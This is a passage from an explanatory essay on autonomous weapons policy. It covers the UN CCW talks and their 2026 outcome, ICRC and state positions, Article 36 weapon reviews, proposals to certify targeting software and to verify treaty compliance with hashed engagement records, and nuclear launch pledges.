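The second, third and fourth concern one ship, and its crew can often correct them within minutes or by moving the ship away. The first and last may point to a fault in every copy of the software, so either one should suspend automatic mode across the fleet until someone finds the cause.

A captain under missile attack may still have to switch the gun back on, because the crew can't reliably approve shots in six seconds. The rules should allow this for the length of the attack and require a record of it. Someone outside the programme that wrote the update should decide whether to lift the suspension for good, after seeing the results of the new tests.

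## What the autonomous weapons debate adds

A country's approval process covers only its own weapons. Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They keep returning to whether people can foresee what such a weapon will do, whether people control it, and who is responsible when it hits the wrong target. The answers depend partly on test results. A captain who doesn't know how often the ship's gun fires at airliners can't foresee the effects of switching it to automatic mode or choose sensible limits for it, and it would be hard to blame the captain fairly if the gun then shot one down.

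### Missiles, people and nuclear warnings

The word "autonomous" covers weapons with very different risks, and nuclear warning raises some of the same questions without being a weapon at all.

| | Gun that fires at incoming missiles | Weapon that searches for people | Nuclear early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software must establish | Speed, height, course and type of object | Whether someone is a fighter who has not surrendered or been wounded | Whether missiles are on their way |
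| Who suffers from a false alarm | People in an aircraft | Civilians, or soldiers the law protects | Possibly millions of people |
| Time for a human check | Seconds | Often minutes or more | Minutes |
| Hardest evidence to get | Performance against new missiles and unusual aircraft | A testable description of a lawful target | Performance in a real attack |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would accept autonomous weapons that fire only at objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. An anti-ship missile could not change in this way because it has no civilian use.

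People's status can change even faster. A fighter who drops a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, so a weapon's correct selection may be wrong two seconds later. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The risk is greater where civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose a weapon searches a town with 500 civilians and 5 fighters, and its recogniser mistakes one civilian in 100 for a fighter. Even if it finds every fighter, half of the people it selects will be civilians.

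The ICRC also warns that police might use such weapons if states develop them, and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them. Better recognition wouldn't remove that risk.

### What the UN experts agreed

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible international instrument (Italy's disarmament delegation, 2026). The elements create no legal duties of their own. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death, without intervention by its operator. Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), quotes the definition in full.

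Before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded how the group understood this definition, according to an automatic UN transcript. The definition applies to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system is autonomous if people name only a category of target and the system chooses targets within it. If people pick out a particular formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. The Pentagon's definitions make a similar distinction. A ship's gun that can fire at any fast incoming object, including a crewed aircraft, would therefore seem to fall within the UN definition too.

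Sari worries about what the definition covers. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the final version covers components "operating together". A radar that sometimes passes data to a weapon may now count as part of that weapon and may need a legal review. A verifier would want to examine the radar anyway, since a fault in it could cause a wrong engagement. But if a network can swap one radar for another during a battle, nobody can list all the combinations to test beforehand.

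The clauses on testing and review changed repeatedly. The table gives them as they stood in the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), along with evidence that would show whether a state had complied.

| Subject | What the December 2025 draft says | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated effects | States must not use the weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires | Predictions by its users, compared with what it does in trials |
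| Testing | States should test it, including in realistic simulations of operational use | Error rates for each kind of object, and a simulator checked against live firings |
| Legal review | States should determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances | A review that names the software version and operating conditions |
| Modification | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting or expected effects | Old and new versions run on the same recordings |
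| Automation bias | States should prevent and reduce it "as much as possible" | Shares of wrong and correct recommendations that trained crews refuse |

To test anticipation, testers could give the officers who will use the gun 300 recorded situations, ask them to write down what it will do in each, and then run it on the same situations. If the gun does what they predicted every time, the rule of three puts the rate of surprises below about one in 100 in similar situations. In another session that the United Nations transcribed, Singapore pointed out that the law requires reasonable expectations, not perfect prediction. That is fair, but somebody still has to decide how many surprises are acceptable.

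The modification clause doesn't define "significantly". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, Britain asks for "material" instead, because lawyers who review weapons already use that word. Neither word gives engineers a number, and counting changed decisions wouldn't work. In a test on 10,000 recorded tracks, an update that makes the gun decide to fire at two airliners it previously ignored needs review more than one that makes it ignore 200 birds it previously fired at.

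The automation-bias clause is even weaker, because a state could claim to have mitigated the bias by giving its crews an hour's lecture. To show that the lecture helped, testers would have to plant errors before and after it and compare how many the crews caught.

### What the final text lost

Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the final report of the UN talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or the design and development of weapons. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post report, adds that the two delegations removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

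"Predictable" and "reliable" describe different properties. A gun that always fires at a friendly helicopter with a broken transmitter is predictable to anyone who knows about the fault, but it isn't reliable around such helicopters. A gun that errs at random on one track in a million is reliable, though nobody can predict which track it will get wrong. Traceability, as Britain explained to the group, concerns the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind an output. Investigators need this ability after a wrong engagement.

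Engineers will need much the same evidence even though these words were deleted. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told delegates afterwards that the report's risk measures still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army can hardly do that with a weapon whose behaviour it can't predict. The deletion matters more to other governments, which have lost a sentence they could have quoted when asking for test results.

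The requirement to review each target would have suited a targeting aid, whose users can often take more time. But it would have ruled out the automatic mode of the ship's gun against a missile that leaves the crew six seconds to respond. Exempting defence against incoming missiles might have been better than deleting the whole requirement.

### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricts the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. It also wants limits on where, for how long and how often the permitted weapons can fire. Its delegate told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which they can partly do by setting limits beforehand, but doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon.

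That brings the ICRC close to the governments that object to constant human control. Singapore told the group that such control is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Israel said people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. All three positions could allow a gun to fire automatically at missiles. They differ more over whether limits such as a maximum area should be compulsory. Canada said it didn't see the proposed measures as existing obligations or as requirements that must all be met together, while the ICRC said all of them were necessary.

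Support for a treaty has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 a year later, 70 of them voting members of the CCW. Austria argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law differently. Panama wants human control partly so that a court can establish who is responsible for a war crime.

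Russia told the review conference's preparatory committee that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also expects these weapons to reduce harm, and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States made a similar argument about harm in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits, citing more accurate weapons and munitions that disable themselves. These benefits are plausible, but they depend on how well each weapon performs, so a state that claims them has good reason to publish some test results.

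Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, but neither it nor the December draft sets a maximum error rate. Even a binding treaty based on that draft would let each state decide what error rate is acceptable. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would change more, because it would remove a group of weapons that nobody knows how to specify properly.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

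Delegates agreed on a two-year mandate for the expert group. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the group will "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. In December, the ICRC's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the case for banning autonomous weapons that target people.

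### Legal review under Article 36

States can review their weapons without a new treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires its parties, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This review covers the weapon itself and starts long before anyone uses it, whereas the duty to verify a target applies to each attack.

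A lawyer can't answer the question from a sales brochure, so engineers have to supply most of the facts:

- **Can users direct the weapon at a particular military target?** The lawyer needs the rate of wrong engagements for each kind of object, with the number of trials behind it.
- **Can they limit its effects?** Engineers should show that the weapon stops outside its area, after its time limit and when it loses contact with its operator.
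- **When does it fail?** The answer should list known faults, untested conditions and deceptive inputs that have fooled it.
- **Which weapon did the lawyer review?** The file should identify the exact software version and every setting that affects firing.

A single accuracy figure can mislead a lawyer. A lawyer who saw only how well Shaya's radar recogniser did in familiar scenes might approve it for new ones, where it was usually wrong. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows the lawyer to limit approval to the conditions that the trials covered.

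If a weapon keeps learning after delivery, the version in use may differ from the reviewed one within a week. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also change quickly, for guidance on when to review a learning system again. The simplest solution is to stop the weapon from learning in the field. Engineers can instead collect its data, retrain it at home and send the new version for review.

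The quality of these reviews varies, and states mostly keep them secret. Ukraine told the expert group that some parties to the protocol have no review procedure, while some non-parties have effective ones. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Turkey, also not a party, stated that the UN report leaves each country to conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily. States could share test methods without revealing which decoys had worked.

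### Certifying the weapon instead of each shot

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, the engineer and former Navy fighter pilot who co-wrote the Tomahawk study, proposes "meaningful human certification" instead of human control of each shot. She argues that people under pressure misidentify targets, so their approval guarantees little. She would leave strategic decisions to people and allow an autonomous weapon only if it was protected against cyber attack and rigorous, objective tests had shown that it did better than people in similar circumstances.

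Past wrong engagements support her premise. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg approved their shots, and their approval did not prevent the mistakes. A rule that requires a person to press a button relies on an untested safeguard unless someone measures how often that person catches errors.

Her comparison is also practical for some weapons. Suppose trained crews wrongly decide to fire on two in every 1,000 harmless tracks, and the software on one. A test would need about 18,500 recorded tracks each for the crews and the software to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At a minute a track, the crews would take about 308 hours, or 26 hours each for 12 officers, while the software could finish in under an hour.

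Software that does better than people on average could still cause a much worse disaster. If one tired officer mistakes a jet for a missile, an officer on another ship may get it right. Every copy of the software will make the same mistake when it receives the same data, and an enemy who finds that mistake can cause it repeatedly. A certificate should therefore include the results of a search for such failures and a limit on how many shots the weapon can fire before someone checks it.

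The certificate also stops being good evidence when engineers retrain the recogniser or the weapon moves to a new landscape, but a human reviewer may still catch some errors in those cases. There is little reason to give a targeting aid only one of the two safeguards.

Certification suits the ship's gun best. People can't reliably check each shot in six seconds, but testers can run the software on thousands of real airliner tracks. A weapon that searches for people is much harder to certify, because testers must first agree on what surrender looks like on camera. Cummings doubts that computer vision copes well with uncertain, changing surroundings, so her test, applied honestly, would probably keep many of these weapons out of service. The test could not certify a nuclear launch system, because nobody has representative trials of a nuclear attack.

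### Checking what another state does

A government that certifies its own weapon can see the code, the wiring and the test results. Checking that another state keeps to a treaty is a different task. Suppose a treaty banned firing at people without human approval, and inspectors found this program in a weapon:

```
approved = read_approval_signal()
if target_valid and approved:
    fire
```

Inspectors could prove that the software never fires without an approval signal, but the proof would still hold if someone connected a small circuit that always sent that signal. The owner could also load another program an hour after the inspectors left. Comparing the installed program with an approved copy wouldn't reliably detect the change, because the owner controls the computer that reports which program it is running.

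Inspectors may never see a weapon's source code or training data. Turkey put on record that nothing in the UN report should require a state to share them. Some weapons may also have a lawful automatic mode for use against missiles, so finding that mode wouldn't show that anyone had used it against people.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They would check what a state had done with its weapons. In outline, it works like this:

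1. During each engagement, the weapon system records the sensor data, what the operator saw and did, and the times.
2. A computer calculates a hash of the record, a short number that changes if anyone alters the record and that doesn't reveal its contents.
3. The state keeps the record secret and gives the hash to a treaty organisation.
4. If the organisation later has questions about that engagement, the state shows its inspectors the record. They recalculate the hash and compare the two.

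The state then can't invent an operator's approval months later, when an investigation begins. Inspectors could also check a random sample instead of opening every file. If one record in ten showed no human approval, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such record by opening 29. If one in 100 did, they would need to open 299 for the same chance. They could also use the records to settle disputes about whether an operator spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a target.

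A state could evade the scheme by leaving an engagement out altogether. Inspectors would then need wreckage, witnesses or satellite pictures to show that a shot had been fired. Once they had shown that, the missing hash would also be evidence. A state could also create a false record before calculating the hash by having a script press the approval button. The hash shows that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record was true. Sealed recorders and a personal key for each operator would make forgery harder, though the state would probably build or install them itself.

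Jamming could delay the hash and give a cheat time to edit the file, so the rules would need a short deadline and an explanation for every late delivery. The hardest case is a state that obeys the treaty for years while keeping an automatic mode ready for the first day of a war. Records of past engagements can't reveal a mode that nobody has used, so the scheme is better at exposing violations than at preventing them.

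The December draft contained nothing this ambitious. It called for each state to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, which would leave each state to investigate itself.

### Pledges on nuclear launch

The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so some nuclear-armed states have made separate promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

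The 2022 pledge, like the Pentagon's own promise that year, covers both the decision and the critical steps that inform it, while the 2024 wording covers only the decision. Neither pledge specifies how much time or independent evidence the people involved need.

Outsiders can't verify either promise. Gubrud and Altmann's method needs engagements to record, and there have been no nuclear launches in war since they proposed it. States could seal records of their warnings instead. NORAD held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979, so there would be enough to sample. But opening those records would show a rival what the satellites and radars can detect, so states are unlikely to allow it. Without access to such records, outsiders may learn little. For example, decades later they still don't know exactly what Perimeter's officers could refuse to do.

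A state can check its own promise more thoroughly, for example through exercises that feed the software a false attack to see who notices. Other governments could ask for a description of those exercises without asking for the sensor data. They would still have to trust the answer, but they would know whether the state had tested its promise.
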